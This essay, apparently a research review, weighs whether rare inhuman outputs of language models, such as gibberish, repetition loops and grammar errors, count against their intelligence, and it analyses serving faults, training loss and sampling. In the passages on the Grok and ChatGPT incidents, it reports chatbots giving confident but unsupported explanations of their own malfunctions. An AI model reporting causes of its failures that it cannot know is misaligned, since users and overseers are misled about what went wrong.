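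The models got 43% of the answers wrong, so these errors weren't rare either. Only the prompts were unusual, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot whether a convoluted sentence about an athlete's stolen trophy is missing a verb. The study tests whether unusual questions can distinguish between two processes that both write fluent English.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that using grammar and judging it are different skills. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which of the two the GPT-3 models rated as more probable. Both models did perfectly or almost perfectly on everything except sentences with nested clauses, where the human participants were also below chance, at 47.1%. Hu and colleagues then gave several models the exact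 prompt that people had seen, which told them to answer C or N. The two GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the people.

They also questioned the answer key. About 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had coded as ungrammatical. If people disagree that much, a model that departs from the key may still be behaving as humans do. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also describes direct questions about grammaticality as an unreliable method that may underestimate models' syntactic competence.

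In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that choosing between two sentences is a different task from judging one. They looked for a single cut-off in the models' probabilities that would separate good sentences from bad, and the best one classified only 58% to 60% correctly. This is a harsh test, because a long sentence or one with unusual words has a low probability however good its grammar. They also made a more interesting complaint about the scoring. Hu and colleagues had counted one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as correct because it contained the right letter, even though no person would give that answer.

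Newer models soon changed the results. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) repeated half of the test with GPT-4, which scored 80% against 76% for people. GPT-4 changed its answer to a repeated question 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people, so a changed answer raises the odds that a participant is GPT-4 rather than a person by a factor of only 1.3. Dentella and colleagues still found that the pattern differed, since GPT-4 beat people only on the grammatical sentences. They also warned that GPT-4 might have encountered the test sentences, which were already online.

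To avoid questions about grammar, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, tested seven models and 400 people on simple comprehension. In a typical item, John deceived Mary and Lucy "was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The models as a group were at chance, and the best, GPT-4, got 83%. The researchers called the models' mistakes "distinctly non-human" and pointed out that 51 people answered everything correctly, which GPT-4 did not. But the other 349 people also made mistakes, and a mistake is evidence about the process only if it is of a kind that people seldom make. All of these models are several generations old, so the scores are no guide to current ones.

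### Same answers by different routes

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and Marcus give the most direct recent statement of the diagnostic argument in their reply to the essay by Chen and colleagues. They point to a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did so with pictures they had never seen. The pigeons sorted the pictures as a person might, but that doesn't show that they could reason about people in any other way.

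Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus draw their main evidence about language models from a comparison of how people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently. The researchers conclude that similar behaviour provides "no insight" into whether a system has judgement or can generalise reliably.

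That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. They know that the models differ from people because the models behaved differently when the evidence was poor. Similarly, we find out what a pigeon has learned by giving it new tasks and seeing what it does. Their examples support looking at behaviour in unusual conditions, where different processes are more likely to produce different behaviour, but they don't show that behaviour is uninformative.

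Marcus's earlier essay *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be* makes the same point by comparing rockets and cars. Both have compartments that separate the passengers from whatever moves the vehicle, but they move in different ways. His examples of revealing errors come from GPT-5. It made an illustrated list of Canadian prime ministers in which William Lyon Mackenzie King died before he was born. Asked for British prime ministers with an R in their names, it left out Winston Churchill and Keir Starmer. Marcus thinks such errors occur because language models never build proper models of the world, such as one in which birth comes before death.

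In a letter to *Nature* titled *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) goes further, arguing that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. He would accept that a system was intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

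If Vannacci is right, inhuman failures don't matter much, because even a flawless model would fail his test. But his test seems too strict. If neuroscientists explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, people would fail it too, without having become any less intelligent. A model also predicts tokens both when it proves a theorem and when it writes gibberish, so we can't infer from this description which abilities the prediction involves.

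### Errors from another part of the system

The diagnostic argument depends on the same process producing both the strange output and the ordinary ones. Suppose a human novelist's printer scrambles one page in 10,000. However inhuman a scrambled page looks, it is no evidence that the novelist isn't human, because any writer with that printer, human or not, would produce such pages at the same rate, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

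The random draw of tokens or a faulty server can introduce errors into a language model's output, much as a printer can introduce errors into a text. Some of Marcus's examples may be errors of this kind. The dates of the Canadian prime ministers appeared in a generated image, so the error may have come from drawing the picture rather than from the model's knowledge of the dates. The missing Rs may be due to tokenization, because a model receives words or pieces of words rather than single letters. A tester could check by asking for the dates in plain text, or by supplying the names already spelled out. If the errors disappeared, they would be poor evidence about how the model handles history.

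Like unlucky samples, this excuse doesn't explain a mistake that a model repeats in plain text, under greedy decoding and in several wordings. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that a task's auxiliary demands can also hide an ability. A fair test should therefore remove as many of these demands as possible.

Another problem is that a careless version of the argument would wrongly imply that some people lack understanding. About 20% of people believe that 400 is more even than 798, according to *Language models and psychological sciences*. By that argument, these people don't understand even numbers and must get the right answers elsewhere by some trick. A better explanation is that people can know the rule and also have a sense of how typical a number seems, which sometimes affects their answers.

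Psychologists use errors like this to work out how people think, and critics can reasonably use them to show that a model doesn't work as we assumed. Critics go wrong when they conclude from this that the model lacks the ability. A mistake that people never make is good evidence that a model isn't human-like. To show that the model isn't human-level, a critic also needs evidence that its different process does the job worse.

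### Reliability as part of the definition

The definitional argument for that conclusion is shorter. In his own summary, reported in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro accuses people who say that general intelligence has arrived of changing what the term means. He says it originally stood for robustness, generalisation and reliability, and that they have replaced these with good results on benchmarks. His longer essay with Quattrociocchi and Marcus lists ways current systems fall short of the older standard, such as being brittle and sensitive to the wording of prompts.

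They cite a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here can be any game, problem or situation that gives the agent rewards. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

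This definition supports part of the argument. A system that plays chess very well and fails at everything else gets a low score, because it earns reward in few environments. But the score is a weighted average, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also describes it, so rare failures barely lower it. If a model earns full reward except for one interaction in 10,000, where it earns nothing, its score falls by 0.01%.

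Legg and Hutter give an example of an intelligent agent that fails disastrously. Someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note for every "yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say "yes" every time. Unknown to the player, saying "yes" to the thirteenth gets them shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence depends on choosing the actions most likely to succeed, rather than on succeeding in every situation.

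Rare failures matter more under this definition when a single one ruins a long task. Suppose a task takes 10,000 steps, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of gibberish, and any gibberish forfeits the whole reward. The model will avoid gibberish only 37% of the time, so its expected reward falls by 63%. But this loss comes from the penalty for failing, and it would be just as large if the failure were an ordinary human mistake.

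Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mostly criticise failures they think are common. If they are right, those failures would also lower a model's average score, so their case against current models doesn't depend on a worst-case standard. Anyone who denies a model's intelligence over one piece of gibberish in 10,000 outputs does need such a standard, and Legg and Hutter don't provide one. That person would have to say how reliable an intelligent system must be and check that people are that reliable.

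## The case for separating intelligence from likeness to humans

The third view separates intelligence from likeness to humans. Chen and colleagues, for example, say that general intelligence need not be humanlike. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the fullest defence of this view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

### Why intelligence may not fit on one scale

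Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against what they call the linear model, which assumes that every intelligent being has at least a rough place on a single scale. On this scale, narrow AI such as a chess program is below people, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about level with them, and superintelligence is far above them. Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially also assume such a scale, because a graph of that growth needs a single measure of intelligence on its vertical axis.

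In their view, "human-level" is a poor threshold for intelligence. People keep moving it, as they did when machines mastered chess and chess stopped counting as a pinnacle of intellect. It is also vague, because someone has to decide how much each ability counts, and equally plausible formulas will give the same system very different scores. It is also unclear why the human pattern of strengths should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they lack some human abilities, such as spelling.

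Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can be measured. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Legg and Hutter's definition is similar, but it combines performance across all environments into one number, giving simpler environments more weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such weighting is arbitrary. Human intelligence also looks narrow if the list of environments is long enough, since almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea.

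Benchmark scores seem to show the opposite, since a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on the rest. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models' scores on the same five benchmarks and found that one weighted combination of the scores captured 90% of the variation between models, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human test batteries. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and ten benchmarks, where one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

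But later models tend to be better at everything, which would produce this pattern even if the abilities had little else in common. The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the share peaked at 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and fell to 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, although the last group contains only four models. More importantly, these results only rank models against each other. They don't show whether a person or a model is more intelligent when each beats the other at a different task.

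### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking how familiar an intelligence is, meaning how much it resembles ours. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. The Turing test measures outward familiarity in conversation. Familiarity comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is the least familiar kind yet. Familiarity also depends on who "we" are, and they want people to state whom they mean.

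An intelligence can be strange without being weak. Schwitzgebel's earlier post *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023) gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go by four games to one in 2016. It played some winning moves that no skilled person would have played, and in the game it lost it made mistakes typical of simple programs. Schwitzgebel argues that the world is too complex for any limited being to handle without shortcuts, and that different shortcuts fail in different places. For example, people see two equal lines as unequal in the Müller-Lyer illusion because of the arrowheads at their ends, a mistake that an intelligence with different shortcuts might consider remarkably stupid.

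Outward likeness is also weak evidence of inward likeness. The post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* describes a hypothetical language model trained on the internet of an alien civilisation, and raises the question of whether it would think like the aliens or like our own language models. The post also discusses the Python session with the swapped variables, and its conclusion is nearly the opposite of that reached by the programmer who saw human inattention in it. An answer can go wrong in many ways, so two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons.

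### What an absurd error proves

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this argument to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail. A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Critics have concluded that such classifiers never learned the concepts behind the labels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer with a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the images that people can't see. On this reading, the classifier sorts pictures by an alien method that works well in most conditions but fails in different cases than people do.

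They conclude that a system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but that this alone doesn't disprove its general intelligence. They reason the same way about successes. A high IQ score may indicate wider abilities in people, but testers can't assume that it does in a machine. Testers should therefore not generalise from one kind of task to a system's overall ability, whether the result is very bad or very good.

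A linear scale of intelligence leaves room for rare failures, because a position on the scale can represent a probability of success. Chess ratings, for example, put all players on one scale, and grandmasters still blunder occasionally. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore wrong to say that if intelligence were linear, a single egregious mistake would be enough to show that a system was nowhere near our level. Correcting this error helps their conclusion, because it then holds even if the linear model is right.

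They also write in the abstract that such errors "on their own do not demonstrate" a lack of general intelligence, which seems correct. In the closing section, they make the stronger claim that sceptics can't justifiably use a bizarre failure on a small range of tasks as any evidence against general intelligence. That is too strong, because they define generality as the range of goals a system can achieve. By that definition, each goal a system can't achieve is a little evidence against its generality.

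The reply based on Ilyas's experiment doesn't cover gibberish either. A model may misread a picture because of real features that people can't see, but a string of unrelated words isn't a sensible answer even to a different question. An illusion also works every time, so an inhuman output is much like a blind spot only if a particular prompt always triggers it.

### A more sceptical reading of the same unevenness

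The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is less reassured by this unevenness. In *Jagged Intelligence*, which The Yale Review published in June 2026, she argues that a model's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at similar ones. One of her examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190 regardless of their size. She reports that when researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks like this to standard problems, all the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. She gives no figures for people on the same problems, so the example shows that the models were unreliable but not that people would have done better.

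Mitchell thinks this undermines using human exams to test models. Exams predict what people can do because of unstated assumptions about them, such as that they haven't memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. So when a model passes a bar exam, we can predict less about its legal work than we could about a human's.

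Mitchell is asking whether a model that solves a problem will also solve a variation of it. Correlations between benchmarks don't measure this, because they compare models with each other. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, which is compatible with models failing on variations. Students in a class could keep the same ranking from one exam to the next even if all of them did badly on the reworded questions in the second.

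Chilson and Schwitzgebel would accept most of what Mitchell says about tests, and differ from her mainly in emphasis. They warn against missing an intelligence because it looks unfamiliar, while she warns against crediting a system with abilities that nobody has properly tested. She recommends the kind of controlled experiment that psychologists use with babies and animals.

### Why a difference need not be a deficiency

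Language models didn't evolve, usually have no body, and can run as many copies at once, but none of these differences shows that they are inferior to people. Some of their defenders still resist any suggestion that models differ from people. In *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, the philosopher Robert Long imagines a "sneerer" who says that models can't be conscious because they make things up, and a "defender" who replies that people make things up too. Long thinks the defender is right that confused and fallible beings can still be smart, but wrong to treat admitting any difference as a concession.

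Long still thinks that errors can be informative if the argument is based on a specific pattern. His example is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to conclude that B is A. This suggests that it stores knowledge quite differently from a person.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, name two mistakes that critics of language models make. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something else may have caused it. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is assuming that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from ours. A model with a general method for adding would be competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas one that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not, because it couldn't do sums outside the table.

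One way to tell a good excuse for a system's failure from a bad one is to ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used for clock times. The network developed a general method, but memorised answers kept interfering with it until later training removed them. The researchers could see both processes inside the network, so they didn't have to guess that it had an ability its errors concealed.

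Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". Without evidence of that sort, this definition is as easy to abuse as Chomsky's distinction. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes the opposite danger, a tendency to hold models to near-perfect accuracy while excusing people's mistakes as slips.

### Four verdicts on the one-in-10,000 model

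None of these writers discusses the one-in-10,000 model, so the verdicts below are inferences from what they do say.

On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's premises, the gibberish doesn't refute the model's intelligence, and the good outputs establish it only for the kinds of task they cover. Because likeness is a matter of degree, the model is also still outwardly about as familiar as a machine could be. It may be very strange inwardly, but its outputs can't show whether it is. Separating intelligence from likeness therefore means only that whether the model is intelligent and whether it is human-like are questions to answer separately, not that it isn't human-like.

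Mitchell would probably ask which prompts produced the 9,999 good outputs. If they were all ordinary requests, she would have little reason to expect good replies to unusual ones, and would probably consider human-level ability unproven. She takes bizarre errors as a sign that whatever models of the world these systems have aren't like ours, so she would probably also deny that the language model is inwardly human-like.

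Long would care whether the gibberish follows a pattern, because gibberish that always comes after the same rare string is a much better clue to how the model processes text than gibberish scattered at random. Neither kind would show that the model is less intelligent than the writer it matches.

Millière and Rathkopf would judge a model's gibberish by its cause. An unlucky random draw would not count against the model's competence, but if the computation behind its good replies also produces the gibberish, the failure counts against its competence, at least on prompts of that kind.

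### A profile of successes and failures

The view can be tested even though no single success or error settles whether a system is intelligent, because many weak results together can be strong evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence relative to goals and environments, so the natural way to report it is a profile of how often a system succeeds at stated tasks under stated conditions.

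In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile of this kind. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would test each with several unpublished tasks. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the profile gives the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms. The profile records what a system can do and not how it does it, so it measures ability separately from inward likeness.

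This profile would miss the gibberish, however. Burnell and colleagues treat variation between repeated attempts as a source of uncertainty in the scores, and one failure in 10,000 would hardly change any of them. To describe a model with a tail, a profile needs a separate column for inhuman outputs, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Task and conditions | Model succeeds | People succeed | Model's inhuman outputs per 10,000 |
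|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, usual wording | 97% | 90% | 1 |
| Word problems with an irrelevant remark | 70% | 85% | 1 |
| Letters, ordinary requests | 95% | 93% | 1 |
| Letters, requests containing odd strings | 60% | 92% | 3,000 |

This model is better than people at ordinary word problems, but worse when the problem includes an irrelevant remark. Its letters are seldom inhuman unless the request contains an odd string. Evidence can now refute claims about the model. For example, the second row refutes the claim that it is human-level at word problems however they are worded. Testers need to choose the tasks and conditions in advance, because otherwise a defender of the claim could excuse each failure by adding a new row for it.

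As Mitchell worried, a list of past results doesn't by itself predict new ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to solve this by rating every question for the demands it makes. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same method, GPT-4o assigns the ratings, from 0 to 5, on scales such as quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information. The irrelevant remark in the kiwi problem would presumably raise its rating on the second scale. By comparing the ratings with a model's results, testers can estimate what level of each demand the model can handle and predict how it will do on new questions. *General Scales* reports high predictive power even on new tasks and benchmarks. If that holds up, the unevenness is more orderly than Mitchell suggests. But a question's ratings can't predict when an unlucky random draw in answering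 it will produce gibberish.

The main drawback of a profile is that it doesn't give a simple answer. If one system does at least as well as another in every row, the comparison is easy. Otherwise somebody has to decide how much each row matters, and that decision can determine the result. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored GPT-5 in ten areas of ability and averaged the scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, gives that average as 58% and shows that the same ten scores produce 16% with a geometric mean, which penalises unevenness, and 0% with a harmonic mean, which penalises it more.

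Even the 16% depends on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would have halved the result to 8%. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that any single score is arbitrary, at least for systems as uneven as GPT-5 was in 2025.

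A test of being human-level could avoid averaging by setting a threshold for each faculty, but most people would fail it if each threshold were the human median. One of Burnell and colleagues' example profiles, a system that scores above the median person in all ten faculties, would pass this test. If the ten abilities were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would pass. The real share is higher because human abilities are correlated, but it can't be more than half, and it would reach half only if the same people were above the median in every faculty.

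## What causes rare inhuman outputs

The one-in-10,000 example leaves open why the model produces gibberish. The diagnostic argument works only if the cause of a real failure is part of the process that produces the model's ordinary text. One way to check is to imagine a model that works internally exactly as a person does, with the same servers, training and sampling as the real one. If the imagined model would fail in the same way, the failure isn't evidence that the real model is unlike a person.

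### Faults in serving a model

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers. To run a chatbot, a company also needs software that sends each user's request to a server, spreads the calculations over many chips and picks the tokens that make up the reply. A fault in this software can turn replies into nonsense without any change to the model.

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT gave users nonsensical responses. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes them to a bug introduced by an optimisation. The programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips gave incorrect results in certain configurations, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers for its tokens and produced words that made no sense together. ChatGPT was working normally again about seven and a half hours after OpenAI began to investigate. OpenAI didn't disclose how many users received nonsensical responses.

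Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives a much fuller account of faults in Claude models during August and early September 2025. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of worse replies than usual while others noticed nothing. Anthropic doesn't describe these replies as gibberish.

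The other two faults changed which tokens the model produced. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic does not say how many replies this fault affected.

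The last fault was in the code that picks tokens. To save time, this code used an approximate method to find the most probable ones. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together), the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. For example, it could remove "Paris" from the options for completing "The capital of France is". The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An older workaround had hidden the problem until Anthropic, believing it had fixed the underlying cause, removed the workaround.

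Anthropic also offers its models through Amazon's and Google's platforms, where neither of the two token faults appeared. This is close to a controlled experiment, because the same models wrote normal text on one set of machines and stray Thai on another. The stray Thai is therefore not evidence about how the models write normal text, since even a perfectly human-like model would have produced it on the faulty machines.

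The cause of Grok's word salad in August 2026 is much less certain. Users noticed it from 19 August in Grok Lite. The American Bazaar reports no similar complaints from people using Grok inside X. One user typed "balls" and got a reply beginning "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". According to TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web*, users described replies that started sensibly and then became incoherent. The mobile apps seemed to work normally, and the complaints had stopped by that Friday. TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the problem.

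A failure that appears in one product, such as Grok Lite, and disappears within days could be a serving fault or a bad model update that was quickly withdrawn. The two would look the same from outside. TecnoAndroid notes that xAI published no technical explanation and no count of affected users. It adds that AI companies generally publish no analysis of such incidents, though OpenAI and Anthropic have done so.

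The only explanation of the Grok failure was a post that called it a "rare temporary generation glitch". The American Bazaar presents this as a company statement, but Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* attributes it to the official Grok account and doubts that a chatbot can explain its own malfunction. A chatbot can't normally see its servers' fault logs, so its explanation is a guess, and no published measurement supports the word "rare".

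ChatGPT generated an equally empty explanation in spring 2026, when users complained of Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Russian words in its replies. The explanation was that the words had slipped in by mistake, according to *Alerta por fallos recurrentes en ChatGPT* in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. The article calls the problem a programming fault, but the only OpenAI statement it quotes is a general description of tokens. The stray words resemble the ones that Anthropic traced to a faulty configuration. But a model can also learn to mix languages during training, as one of DeepSeek's did in 2025, so the stray words alone don't show what caused them.

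Two of these four incidents came from serving faults, and two have no established cause. None of the four is good evidence that language models work differently from people, though people often cite such bursts of gibberish as proof.

### Why training leaves some gibberish in place

Gibberish can also come from the trained model itself, even when all the surrounding software works correctly. Engineers first train a model to predict existing text by reducing its loss. The loss on each token of the text is −ln of the probability the model gave that token, and the loss on the whole text is the sum of these.

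Let p be the distribution of human texts and g a distribution of gibberish. The model in the one-in-10,000 example then has the distribution

q = (1 − ε)p + εg,

where ε is 0.0001. Its average loss on human text exceeds that of a perfect copy of p by an amount that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over all texts x. Since εg(x) can't be negative, q(x) is always at least (1 − ε)p(x). The ratio p(x)/q(x) is therefore never more than 1/(1 − ε), and the average of its logarithm is never more than −ln(1 − ε). For a small ε, that is about ε itself. The gibberish costs the model at most about 0.0001 nats per text, a nat being the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones.

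This is a tiny amount. Suppose the model's loss averages 2 nats per token, or 1,000 nats for a 500-token text. The gibberish then accounts for one ten-millionth of the total. Raising the model's probability for a single token in each text from 50% to 50.005% would reduce the loss by as much as removing the gibberish. Training pushes the model to remove the gibberish, but many other improvements would reduce the loss far more.

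Gibberish raises the loss so little because this kind of training evaluates the model only on text that people wrote. It does so only by taking probability away from human texts, and the loss is the same whether that probability goes to word salad or to slightly odd text.

The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), can be much larger. It averages over the model's own texts and measures how improbable they would be as human writing. If people would never produce the gibberish, its probability under p is zero and the divergence is infinite, however small ε is. The divergence can also be large if that probability is tiny but not zero. For gibberish that is e²⁰⁰⁰ times less probable under p than under q, it is about 0.2 nats per text, some 2,000 times the divergence in the other direction.

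Engineers can't train on this reverse measure directly, because nobody knows the probability that a person would write a given text. In later stages of training, people or programs grade the model's own outputs and can penalise gibberish when it appears. But a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs rarely reaches a grader, so this training has few chances to correct it.

The calculation shows that training does little to remove gibberish, but it doesn't show that a model will have gibberish to remove. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) tested directly whether models give sentences the wrong probability. The true probability of an English sentence is unknown, so they made an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and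 treated its output as the language. Then they trained new models on a million sentences of that language and compared their probabilities with the true ones.

The new models gave too little probability to sentences of the language, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. To find where the missing probability had gone, the researchers took sentences of the language and applied up to 30 random changes to each, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a token each time. The model they tested gave roughly the right probability to sentences with a few changes, but too much to sentences with many changes and to random strings of tokens.

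LeBrun and colleagues illustrate the difference between rare and ill-formed text with two sentences that had probably never appeared in English. One is about a park pond filled to the brim with Diet Coke. The other is "Certain nak indicate liberationing among theorter codity voters vandalized." A model with the distortion they found would give the first too little probability and the second too much. As the number of training sentences rose to 30 million, the shortfall shrank and then levelled off.

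The models were small by today's standards, and LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language probably had less structure than a real one. They also measured the error in each sentence's probability rather than how often a user would see garbled text. These can differ because a garbled sentence that a model makes a million times too probable can still be so improbable that no user ever sees it.

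The same network writes this sort of gibberish and the ordinary text, but the gibberish is weak evidence about how the network works. The calculation of the loss doesn't depend on the network's inner workings. Eliminating the gibberish would lower the loss by only 0.0001 nats per text, whether the network reasoned just as people do or relied on shallow word patterns. Training would therefore do very little to remove the gibberish in either case, so we might find it in both kinds of network.

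### Unlucky draws

Randomly drawing tokens produces gibberish only because the network's probabilities are slightly wrong. Sampling from exactly human probabilities would produce text exactly like a human's. Truncated sampling compensates for the network's errors by excluding the least probable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, while nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold. Anthropic gives 0.99 and 0.999 as typical thresholds.

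The difference between these two settings can be large. In the earlier example, 50,000 unsuitable tokens have probabilities that add up to half a percent at each step. If every suitable token is more probable than any of them, a threshold of 0.99 excludes all 50,000. A threshold of 0.999 keeps about 40,000 of them, and a 500-token reply then has an 87% chance of including at least one, only slightly lower than the 92% without truncation. However, a strict threshold also excludes unusual words that a person might well have used. No threshold helps when a bad token has a high probability, which is presumably why the Thai greetings appeared.

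Suppose each token has a probability δ of being a slip that ruins the rest of the reply. If slips are independent, the formula for repeated outputs also applies to tokens, and a reply of T tokens goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^T. With δ at one in 100,000, this is about 1% for a 1,000-token reply and 63% for a 100,000-token one. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, used the same formula in talks in 2023 to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed. He applied it to correctness. If each token has a fixed chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the answer's length. He thought only a major redesign could fix this.

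The arithmetic is right, but critics reject its assumptions, one of which is that errors at different tokens are independent. Suppose that 99% of prompts carry no risk, and that on the other 1% each token has a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal error. The average risk per token is still one in 100,000, but the failure rate at 100,000 tokens is 1% instead of 63%, because the errors are concentrated on the same few prompts.

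The formula also assumes that every slip ruins the reply. If a model recovers from 99% of its slips, the failure rate for a 1,000-token reply falls from 1% to 0.01%. There is some evidence that recovery is common. Anthropic's tests failed to detect the faults of 2025, and the company attributes this partly to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes. A model that checks its work can also correct an error several paragraphs later.

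Models sometimes fail to recover, though. A model learns mostly from text that makes sense, so once its own reply contains some nonsense, it has to continue a kind of text that was rare in its training data. Its predictions may then get progressively worse. Grok's replies, which reportedly began well and then collapsed, fit this description, although a server fault that started partway through a reply would look the same.

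Sampling one unlikely token is poor evidence about how a model normally writes, but what the model does afterwards is more informative. A person who typed one wrong word would usually notice and carry on, and a model that does the same is behaving as a person would. If one stray token reliably makes the rest of the page incoherent, the model depends on its recent text in a way that people don't.

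### Endless loops

Truncation does not prevent repetition and can make it worse. Holtzman and colleagues, who proposed nucleus sampling in 2019, found that each repetition of a phrase makes a model more likely to repeat it again. Under greedy decoding, a loop becomes permanent once the repeated phrase is always the top choice.

With sampling, whether a repetition loop ends depends on how fast the chance of escape falls. If the model has a steady 10% chance of escaping after each repetition, the loop lasts about ten repetitions on average. But if the chance starts at 50% and halves each time, there is a 29% probability that the loop never ends. Nucleus sampling can make escape impossible, because once the next token of the loop has a probability above the threshold, it is the only one that can be sampled.

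Copying recent text is usually a good way to predict what comes next. Names recur throughout a story, songs have choruses, and tables repeat the same words across rows. If a page contains the same sentence twenty times, a person guessing the next sentence would also bet on a twenty-first, but a person writing the page would have stopped repeating it long before. A loop therefore reveals a difference between predicting text and writing it, which is also present in ordinary output but doesn't show when both give the same result.

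### Tokens that a model hardly ever saw

Glitch tokens cause trouble because the model never learned how to use them. Engineers usually set the vocabulary before they train the model. They start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, so a string that is common enough there becomes a single token. If that string is almost absent from the training text, the model is hardly ever trained on its token.

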